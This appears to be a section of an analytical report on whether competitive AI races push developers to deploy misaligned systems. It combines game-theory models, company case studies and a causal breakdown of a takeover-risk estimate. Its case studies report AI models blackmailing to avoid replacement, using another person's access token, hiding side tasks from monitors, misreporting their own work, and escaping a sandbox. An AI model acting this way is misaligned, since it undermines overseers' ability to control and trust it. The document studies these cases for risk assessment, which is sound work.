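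Gan's labs also respond to better safety by racing harder, but this cancels only part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same pace, but it falls only to 66% because they speed up. One likely reason the result differs from Stafford's is that Gan's labs adjust their speed gradually, whereas Stafford's states jump from a cautious version to a reckless one.

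A larger technical lead can also make the race safer or more dangerous. In the two-team example above, a bigger lead lets the winner be more careful. Stafford and colleagues find that this holds when enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, because the laggard then waits until it catches up. But a laggard that badly wants to win, and whose inferior technology might work, will risk deploying it. The leader may then rush too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In that case the world is safer if the laggard catches up, since it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better.

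Whether the American lead in Greenblatt's Plan B would reduce the risk therefore depends partly on whether China would give up, wait or gamble.

### Does the prospect of disaster deter anyone?

When the prize is large, a developer may find it rational to deploy an unsafe system even if it would suffer from the disaster itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simple two-player game in which a failure wipes out only the winnings of the player who took the risk. Two careful players get 59 points each. If one player is reckless and the other careful, the reckless one gets 121.6 if nothing goes wrong, and the careful one gets 5.4. Both players are reckless in equilibrium if the chance of failure is below 51.5%. Between 51.5% and about 92%, mutual care and mutual recklessness are both equilibria. Above about 92%, mutual care is the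 only equilibrium.

A takeover would harm the other racers too, which weakens the deterrent further. In Gan's model of three labs, each lab counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. If each lab counted all of it but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. If the labs stopped competing to arrive first but still ignored two-thirds of the danger, it would fall to 12%. Under a common speed limit chosen to maximise the labs' combined payoff, it would be 6%. The two pressures multiply each other, so the labs move much faster under both than under either alone.

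Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when racers deploy. In a simplified version with invented numbers, whoever deploys first has a 30% chance of ruining everyone, and a rival is certain to deploy if the developer waits. Ruin is 30% likely either way, so its severity doesn't affect the choice. The choice depends only on the prize, which the developer has a 70% chance of winning if it deploys first and no chance of winning if it waits.

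The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to go ahead. If there is a 20% chance that the rival would wait too, waiting lowers the chance of ruin from 30% to 24%. If a world where nobody deploys is worth zero, the developer should wait once ruin is about twelve times as bad as the prize is good. Many people would say the end of human control is far worse than that.

Other models allow this kind of restraint. Tan describes a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players can sustain cooperation if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the players in that study decide before the race begins, while those in Tan's model are already racing and take their rival's acceleration as given.

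Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion about two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. If both think losing control would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they are almost level and less worried, racing is the only stable outcome. In intermediate cases, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. The outcome depends on how bad the states *believe* a loss of control would be, so evidence that changes governments' minds could end a race even if the technology stays the same.

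Fudenberg and Koh give exact thresholds for two firms. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the firms start level with safety knowledge, they can't sustain lasting restraint when the effective hazard, a measure of how quickly racing brings disaster, is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). Permanent racing is not an equilibrium when the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α. With *g* = ½, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and between them the firms may race or hold back.

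So a milder danger can make the race harder to stop. The total risk may still be large, because the firms keep racing. For example, a 1% chance of disaster each month adds up to a 70% chance over ten years.

### If second place is worth having

Most of these models give the winner a large share of the rewards, and Gan's results are sensitive to this assumption. If arriving early mattered half as much to a lab's chance of winning the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%.

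It is unclear how large the advantage of deploying first is. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) points out that early products attract users whose data improves the next version, that better models speed up a lab's own research, and that customers find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. But an essay in Lawfare argues that AI products show few of the network effects that would keep a first mover dominant, and that rivals quickly copy what the leader has learned. The essay also questions whether AI development has a finish line. If it doesn't, a company that falls behind this year may be able to catch up next year.

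A firm can even gain by deploying second. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can deploy a possibly unsafe system now or test it and deploy later. If their systems are similar, each firm can learn from what happens to the other's, so it may prefer to let its rival go first. Early deployment is most likely when being first is valuable and the risk is fairly low. When the risk is high enough, neither firm deploys early, with or without competition.

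But in this model, a firm can withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe, and the other firm survives and can learn from the failure. Those assumptions fit a faulty product better than a successful takeover, after which nobody could withdraw the system.

Sharing research would also remove the incentive to move faster. If the labs in Gan's model published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing also helps foreign rivals, which the model omits.

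### How customers, courts and regulators raise the minimum

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain how outside pressure can prevent a race to the bottom, as it probably does in the drug industry. Customers pay less for a product they distrust, courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators can fine a company or ban the product. Together, these pressures raise the lowest standard at which a company can profitably compete.

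The payoffs below are invented, but the reasoning follows theirs. The numbers show what a firm gets.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 12 | 0 |
| Firm rushes | 16 | 6 |

The firm does better by rushing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual care to mutual haste. Now suppose that rushing brings a penalty of 5, which lowers the bottom row to 11 and 1. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, being careful pays when

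12*p* > 11*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*)

or when *p* is above 50%. A penalty of more than 6 would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. With a smaller penalty, the firms also need some trust in each other.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a larger gain from mutual care, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse result if everyone rushes. They also note that firms which deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against cheats, so a single-round game may make cooperation look less likely than it is. Companies also care about things other than profit.

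The usual safeguards are weaker for AI, though. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and the company that built it may not know either. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Regulators need technical knowledge that is hard to get, and companies can move to another country. Very rapid progress could give one company a decisive advantage before customers or courts could react.

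Liability is hard to apply to takeover, because no court could collect damages afterwards and no company could afford them. Tan calculates that in a two-player race, a penalty equal to twice the harm each player suffers would remove the incentive to deploy recklessly, and argues that the threat could deter players even if nobody could enforce it after a catastrophe. The threat seems unlikely to deter a company that already risks its own destruction by deploying. A penalty for releasing an uncertified system would be more credible, since a court could impose it before any disaster.

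Industries sometimes regulate themselves. Askell and colleagues cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, as more successful than a comparable scheme in the chemical industry, possibly because a government regulator can back it with sanctions. Several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence for their long-term effectiveness as limited.

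### If alignment is cheap

All of this assumes that safety slows a developer down. Reducing the alignment tax in Armstrong's model means that each unit of safety slows a team less. With two teams that know each other's capabilities and an enmity of 0.6, the average chance of disaster is 48%. It falls to 27% if safety slows the teams half as much, and to 6% if it slows them a tenth as much. If safety doesn't slow them at all, every team takes full precautions and there is no disaster, whatever the level of enmity.

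Slowing down is also useless if developers learn nothing from the extra time. In a version of Gan's model where safety knowledge doesn't grow, delay only prolongs exposure to dangerous systems, so even labs acting together would not slow down.

Someone estimating the chance of takeover can therefore use these models as a reason to assign a high probability to Carlsmith's deployment premises, but only if the developers are closely matched, value winning highly, and have to sacrifice a lot to make their systems safe. There must also be no regulator or agreement strong enough to change their incentives. Under those conditions, developers' self-interest may not keep dangerous systems off the market.

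The models can't determine how high the credence should be. Nobody has measured the enmity between AI companies on a scale from 0 to 1, or how much a given amount of safety slows a company down. The realistic-looking probabilities in the models are usually inputs. Roussel and colleagues assume, based on expert surveys, that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and Gan's 75% comes from forecasters who were already worried about a race. Anyone who raised their estimate because of those figures would be counting the same opinions twice.

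The developers in Armstrong's model also know exactly how much risk they are taking, so the model leaves out the mistaken and deceived developers that Carlsmith's premises cover.

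## Have AI companies deployed or held back systems with known faults?

AI companies sometimes disclose which faults they knew about when they released a system, but they rarely publish the probability they assign to it being misaligned. In 2026, two leading companies held systems back.

| Case | What the company knew | Did it mention rivals? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some testers thought the behaviour was slightly off | No | Released it, then withdrew it within days |
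| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | The model resorted to blackmail in a fictional test | No | Released it and published the result |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The model sometimes acted without permission | No | Released it and published the result |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Models had reached systems outside the company | Yes, as a cost of pausing | Paused, added safeguards and resumed |
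| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model was less honest than its predecessor and acted without permission | Not among its stated reasons | Cancelled the release |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Security and alignment fell short of a new standard | Yes, to show that the delay was costly | Delayed training by at least six weeks |

All of these faults are far milder than a takeover, and the companies could correct them.

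### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the decision to release the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone, and nobody had a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the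 model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI does not mention competitors in this account, and the launch is easy to explain without them. The update's training rewarded the model partly for earning a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI then relied on users' approval when it decided to launch, so the same bias affected both the training and the test. A monopolist that wanted to please its customers could have made the same mistake. Competition may still have made OpenAI less patient, but the company would have little reason to say so when explaining its own error.

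In Carlsmith's terms, this was mostly a mistaken deployment. OpenAI had a vague warning and misjudged what it meant. At the time, OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress and did not block launches over them, but it promised to change that.

### Faults in the system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how the company tested the model and what it found, describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails revealed that the fictional company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of trials, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

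Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic trained the model further before launch and judged that the remaining problems did not pose a major new risk, because the model generally preferred to behave safely and was not good at pursuing harmful aims on its own.

According to the card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model was sometimes too eager to finish a task when it was using a computer. In one case it needed to log in to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Instead of asking the user to log in, it used an access token that it had found and knew belonged to somebody else. Anthropic also found that the model had become better at hiding a harmful side task from a monitor when testers told it to carry one out. The company again concluded that the findings were not serious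 enough to prevent a release.

Anthropic does not cite a rival's progress as a reason for either release. OpenAI launched a competing programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on the same day that Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The timing suggests that the two companies watch each other closely, but it doesn't show that either lowered its standards.

### When does accepting a risk suggest pressure?

Both Claude releases were at least mild cases of knowingly deploying a faulty system, because the company had seen the misaligned behaviour and published a description of it. But businesses often release products with known faults, and under the earlier rule for deployment decisions, doing so is weak evidence of competitive pressure.

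In an invented example, releasing a sound model is worth 10 to a developer, releasing a faulty one is worth −2, and further testing is worth 8. The developer releases the model if the chance of a fault is below about 17%. If a rival is about to launch, the value of further testing falls to 4, and the developer releases the model if the chance of a fault is below 50%.

| Loss if the model is faulty | Highest acceptable chance of a fault, no rival | With a rival |
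|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

This developer would release a model with a 10% chance of a minor fault with or without competitive pressure, so outsiders can't tell from that release whether it is under pressure. To tell, they would need to see the developer accept a 17% to 50% chance of such a fault, or change its standard when a rival came closer.

The second row also shows why it is risky to extrapolate from minor faults to disasters. The same developer, with the same attitude to risk, is about 80 times as cautious when the possible loss is 1,000. A company that tolerates flattery in a chatbot may therefore be unwilling to tolerate a similar chance of disaster, but only if it recognises how large the possible loss is and counts harm to other people as well as to itself.

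### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, days or weeks before launch. The model was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

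During a close race, OpenAI dropped a more capable product that was nearly ready because of the results of alignment tests. This is the clearest evidence here against the idea that competitive pressure always leads companies to deploy. In April 2025 OpenAI mainly tracked deception, but by September 2026 deception and the second fault together were enough to stop a launch.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 probably cost OpenAI less than it seems. OpenAI could keep selling the previous model, and it released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The faults made GPT-6.1 a worse product, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work. The decision also followed a summer of embarrassing incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond their instructions. OpenAI had both reputational and safety reasons for caution, so the case can't show what it would do if customers couldn't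 see a model's faults.

The second fault resembles the one Anthropic found in Opus 4.6, a model it released. The two companies' tests aren't directly comparable, and GPT-6.1 may have misbehaved more often or more seriously. Still, companies seem to have no shared standard for how much unauthorised action is acceptable.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI also stopped training twice in 2026, both times after problems that arose before any release. During internal cybersecurity testing in the summer, an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites this incident and early evidence that another model, Astra, might have crossed the company's highest threshold for hacking ability.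 eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also moved resources into safety.

Astra turned out to be over the threshold and required stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, with the right tools, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This ability is dangerous but not in itself a sign of misalignment. It would make a misaligned model much harder to contain.

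OpenAI's second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. It came after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI had also been reviewing incidents on US government websites, which Condon (2026) described in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information. In another, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked.

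OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it did so eleven days later. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are real improvements, but OpenAI decided both what safeguards it needed and whether it had them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a paper by OpenAI staff, argues for a stricter rule that would require companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

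A model can also gain influence on the outside world without anyone deciding to release it, as the model that reached Hugging Face did. Carlsmith's six premises leave out such escapes, and he made only a small extra allowance for them. A company that withholds risky models from customers but runs them in test environments they can escape has dealt with only part of the problem.

OpenAI has cited competition as a reason for wanting other laboratories to pause too. In September, chief executive Sam Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other laboratories, although agreement might be difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In a later post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's pause hurt its competitive position and argued that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground (*OpenAI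 proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The size of that harm is hard to judge from outside. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, and a company with such a shortage may be able to put some of the computers idled by a training pause to profitable use.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's delay is different because no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

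Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than 6–12 months. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The project thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research and development continues during the delay.

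The estimate measures only how much later dangerous systems arrive. The pause could bring a much greater benefit than two or three days of extra time if six weeks of security work prevents a theft of the weights, or if the alignment work improves a model that will later help to train its successors. Nobody outside the company can yet say whether either will happen. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had reached a natural gap between pretraining runs. Another replied that somebody would probably expose a sham pause after such a public announcement.

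Amodei also promised that Anthropic will not use any new model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. If this continued throughout a period of rapid progress, Lifland's group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers lose little by waiting, since the model they already have is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that the inadequacy of the offer nearly left him speechless.

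Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also cites the technology's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think they couldn't.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful systems quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, staying in the race gives an average of 70%, so stopping alone looks worse, at 60%. This holds only if Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. If it made everyone hurry enough to lower both of the original figures by more than ten points, leaving would be better. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

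He believes another effect, which he calls a "Race to the Top", outweighs this one. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers, but the evidence for its strength is mostly his own account.

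### What the written rules say about rivals

Companies have also put in writing what they might do if a competitor is less careful. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

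The clause is based on marginal risk. If criminals can already get help with a biological weapon from a competitor's model, a second model that gives the same help may add little danger. The argument is much weaker for misalignment, because each misaligned system adds its own chance of disaster, however reckless other developers have been. OpenAI wrote the clause for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, not as a general licence to release misaligned models.

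OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards above those of the least careful developer is also modest. If safeguards ran from 0 to 10 and a rival released a system at 3, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 4 and still keep the promise. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent such a large drop, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision in 2025. If another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" and would then press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 the company replaced its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards were inadequate with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the new policy, Anthropic would still delay development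 if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It described some of the measures as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

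These clauses could be read as excuses prepared in advance, but they also resemble the conditional strategies in Fudenberg and Koh's race model. Such a strategy works only if the firms can observe each other and agree on what counts as holding back. The frameworks, however, use different thresholds and leave each company to judge its own compliance. A company could also honestly underestimate a rival's safeguards and lower its own in response.

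OpenAI's clause may change. OpenAI said in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages severe risks, but by August it was rewriting its safety rules.

### Coordination in December 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). A shared measure would make it easier to see which companies were keeping to a limit, though perplexity is only a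 rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

No binding agreement holds the companies or their governments to a common pace. Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none has become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced one. Even a strict American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, and Amodei welcomed a new hotline for reporting incidents. But Donald Trump told reporters the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. After meeting Xi Jinping again in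 November, Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Britain hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, the Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026.

### Is the deployment premise more plausible?

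The releases of GPT-4o and the two Claude models barely affect the plausibility of Carlsmith's high-impact failure premise. Their developers accepted small risks they thought they could correct, as one would expect from ordinary product decisions with or without a race.

Statements about rivals from the companies and their employees are better evidence for the premise. They describe competitive pressure, and three leading developers have written it into their safety policies. They may have an interest in exaggerating it, since blaming competitors makes a company's own risks look unavoidable. But Anthropic weakened a commitment and gave competition as a reason, which is harder to dismiss as exaggeration.

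The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the view that a leading company will release whatever it can sell. However, the faults showed up in tests, and OpenAI had another model on the market within about two months. No company has yet had to decide whether to hold back a model with a serious fault that would take years to fix while a rival was ready to launch.

Nearly all of this evidence also comes from two American companies that talk a lot about safety, while the premise depends heavily on the least careful developer able to build such a system. The record makes it slightly more plausible that somebody will knowingly deploy a system with a risk they consider tolerable, and less plausible that the most cautious companies will ignore an obvious warning. We can learn almost nothing from it about developers being deceived by a model, because a model that had hidden its aims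 from every test would so far look like an ordinary successful release.

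## Can a takeover probability be divided between technical and competitive causes?

Carlsmith's 5% estimate may not divide between competition and the difficulty of aligning AI systems the way a company's revenue divides among its products. A takeover could need both a misaligned system and a developer too rushed to hold it back. Removing either would then prevent the same takeover, so it could be attributed entirely to either one. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they ask how much of a disease is due to genes, diet or smoking.

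### Component causes

People with phenylketonuria inherit genes that stop their bodies from breaking down phenylalanine, a substance in most protein-rich food. If they eat an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up and can cause intellectual disability, which they can avoid by eating very little of it. *Educational note*, an introduction to types of causes in epidemiology, describes the genes and the diet as each necessary but not sufficient for the disease. One can attribute every case to the genes, because nobody without them gets the disease, and nearly every case to diet as well, because the right diet would prevent it.

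*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) calls factors like these "component causes." A sufficient cause is a set of component causes, all of them necessary to that set, that together inevitably produce the disease. The same disease can have several sufficient causes, and a component may belong to one of them or to all.

They give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Each year, there is 1 case per 100,000 people among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would be 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 of their cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk alcohol, their rate would be 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The shares add up to 142% because some cases needed both causes and are counted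 in both shares.

There is no upper limit to the sum of the shares attributed to each cause. *The causal pie model* gives Rothman's example of a light, which needs a bulb, wiring, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. The light goes out if any of these five is missing, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%.

Rothman and Greenland use this point to reject an argument about cancer. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures cause as much as 40% of cancers. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol explained so many cancers that work could explain only a few. The critics wrongly assumed that each cancer has only one cause. Likewise, even if better alignment could prevent 90% of takeovers, competition could be responsible for more than 10%, because a single takeover can have both causes.

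The cause people blame also depends on which causes vary around them. Chickens of a certain strain develop yellow legs if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow legs in only one, and blames the genes. A farmer who keeps only that strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, blames the diet. Rothman and Greenland see "no reasonable way to allocate" the causation between the two. Similarly, two people who agree on every probability could disagree about what takeover depends on. An engineer who takes the AI race for granted may think it depends on alignment research, while a diplomat who takes the difficulty of alignment for granted may think it depends on negotiations.

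Unlike phenylketonuria, takeover doesn't always require both of its causes, since a deceptive system could also fool a monopolist who faces no competition. Misalignment, however, is part of every misaligned takeover by definition, so attributing 100% of the risk to technical causes is always true but uninformative.

Carlsmith expects that an adequate response must address "one or more" of the basic factors behind the problem, such as the difficulty of alignment and the number of developers. As with component causes, addressing one may be enough.

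### Removing the same risk twice

Carlsmith's six credences multiply to 5.14%. Suppose that strong coordination would lower high-impact failure from 65% to 20% and disempowerment from 40% to 25%. Suppose also that if alignment turned out to be easier than he expects, the alignment premise would fall from 40% to 10%. These replacement values are only illustrations, and Carlsmith might reject all of them. They give four totals:

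| | Alignment as hard as Carlsmith expects | Easier alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Competition as Carlsmith expects | 5.14% | 1.28% |
| Strong coordination | 0.99% | 0.25% |

Coordination alone lowers the takeover risk by 4.15 percentage points, and easier alignment alone lowers it by 3.85. These reductions add up to 8 points, which is more than the original risk of 5.14%. Making both changes lowers the risk by 4.89 points.

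The reductions overlap because either change would remove the same 3.11 points. Another 1.04 points would go away only with coordination, and another 0.74 only with easier alignment. The last 0.25 points would remain even with both changes.

Competition's share of the risk can therefore be correctly calculated as either 81% or 20%. The first figure counts the 4.15 of 5.14 points that coordination alone would remove, and the second counts only the 1.04 points that would remain if alignment were easier.

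Coordination also lowers the risk more when alignment is harder. If Soares's 90% replaces Carlsmith's credence in the alignment premise and Carlsmith's other credences stay the same, the same coordination would lower the risk by 9.3 percentage points. Pessimists about alignment therefore have more reason to want an agreement, provided they think it would work equally well.

### Sharing out the overlap

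The Shapley value divides a total among several contributors, in shares that add up to that total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s for games in which players gain by cooperating. To apply it to takeover risk, one removes the technical and competitive causes one at a time, in both possible orders, and averages how much removing each cause lowers the risk.

| Order | Points removed by coordination | Points removed by easier alignment |
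|---|---|---|
| Coordination first | 4.15 | 0.74 |
| Easier alignment first | 1.04 | 3.85 |
| Average | 2.59 | 2.30 |

Competition gets about 2.6 points, or half of the total, and the difficulty of alignment gets 2.3. The remaining 0.25 belongs to neither.

With two causes, this amounts to giving each cause the percentage points that only removing it would eliminate, plus half of the overlap. Splitting the overlap equally is a convention, and no discovery about AI could show that it is correct. Someone who thinks reckless companies deserve most of the blame could assign the whole overlap to competition without contradicting any of the probabilities.

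The shares are also sensitive to the replacement values. If coordination lowered high-impact failure only to 45% and disempowerment to 35%, competition's Shapley share would fall from half to a quarter.

Gan does a similar calculation for three racing labs, but divides the risk between the contest to arrive first and each lab's neglect of the danger it creates for the others. Ending the contest closes 91% of the gap between the risk in a race and the risk under a common speed limit if it is done before ending the neglect, but only 39% if it is done afterward, for an average of 65%.

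These figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe in a race. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the contest's share is 69% if it ends first and 20% if it ends second, for an average of 44%. The contest changes from the larger cause to the smaller one, even though the labs put the same fraction of their computing power into research in both cases.

An average like this can be a useful summary, but it is a poor guide to action. A foundation choosing between campaigning for a treaty and funding alignment research needs to know how much each would achieve, given what others are likely to do. If it expects alignment to be solved anyway, the 1.04-point figure is more relevant to its choice than the 2.59-point one.

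### When slowing down also improves alignment

The example treats coordination and alignment as separate, but companies in a race have less time for safety research. An agreement to slow down might therefore also lower the probability of the alignment premise, say from 40% to 30%. The risk under coordination would then be 0.74% instead of 0.99%. It is unclear whether this further reduction should count as technical or competitive, since the agreement gave researchers the time they used to make the systems safer.

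In an extreme case, an agreement's only effect might be to give researchers enough time to lower the alignment premise to 10%. The risk would fall to 1.28%, the same as if alignment had been easy from the start, and combining the agreement with easy alignment would not lower it further. The Shapley value would assign 1.93 points to each cause. But one could also call all 3.85 points competitive, because a slower race would have removed them, or technical, because the agreement worked only by improving alignment.

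The influence runs in the other direction as well, since cheaper alignment makes a race less dangerous.

Carlsmith's credences also include some chance that developers will coordinate. If he thought strong coordination was 20% likely and put the risk in that case at 0.99%, the risk in the other 80% of cases would have to be about 6.2% for the total to be 5.14%. The difference between the two situations would then be about 5.2 points, rather than the 4.15 points found by subtracting 0.99% from 5.14%. A reader can't make this correction without knowing how likely he thought coordination was.

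### Competition compared with what?

The effect of competition also depends on what would replace it. "No competition" could mean that one company has a monopoly, that rivals keep to a treaty, or that nobody is allowed to build the systems. The numbers below are again invented, except for Carlsmith's starting values.

| What replaces competition | Change to Carlsmith's credences | Total |
|---|---|---|
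| A monopoly | High-impact failure falls from 65% to 45% | 3.6% |
| A verified treaty | High-impact failure falls to 20%, disempowerment from 40% to 25% | 1.0% |
| A ban that usually holds | Timelines falls from 65% to 13% | 1.0% |

Competition makes the probability of takeover more than 4 percentage points higher than it would be under a treaty, but only about 1.6 points higher than under a monopoly, because a monopolist might still be careless or deceived.

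The treaty and the ban give almost the same total takeover probability, but under the treaty people would probably get the benefits of APS systems later, while under the ban most people would never get them. The ban also changes the probability of the timelines premise, which looks purely technical, so sorting Carlsmith's premises into technical and competitive groups can't isolate the effect of competition.

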